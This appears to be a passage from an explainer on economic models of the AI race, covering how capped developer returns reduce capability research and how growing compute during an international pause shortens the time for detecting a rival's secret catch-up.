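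Limiting several rivals' returns might help by shrinking the prize. When Gan cuts π from a half to a quarter, the developers reduce capability research from 50% of their compute to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. An allowed return would still leave some of the prize, because the winner could earn its surplus on a larger rate base.

These percentages depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. Gan chose κ so that three developers would put half their compute into research, and no value of κ produces that result if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. In the model, developers also earn nothing from customers or from owning chips. A chartered developer that did earn a return on its compute would have more reason to keep it in use.

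Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit the speed of development, so the race continues in Gan's model.

### Compute that grows during a pause

Growing compute could also undermine an international agreement to stop developing more capable AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to detect the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

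A developer that earned a return on its compute would have a reason to keep buying chips throughout the pause. If it were in the leading country, its growing stock of chips would give the other country less time to respond to a secret American advance. Gan fixes this response time at 12 months in the main example, and notes that the agreement could fail sooner if the response time shrank.

An American regulator could prevent this by refusing to add new chips to the rate base during a pause, but it would have no control over the follower's compute. The regulator would also have to decide whether customers should keep paying for training chips that the developer had agreed not to use. If it excluded those chips from the rate base, investors would lose money because the developer had kept the agreement, and the developer would have a reason to oppose the next one.
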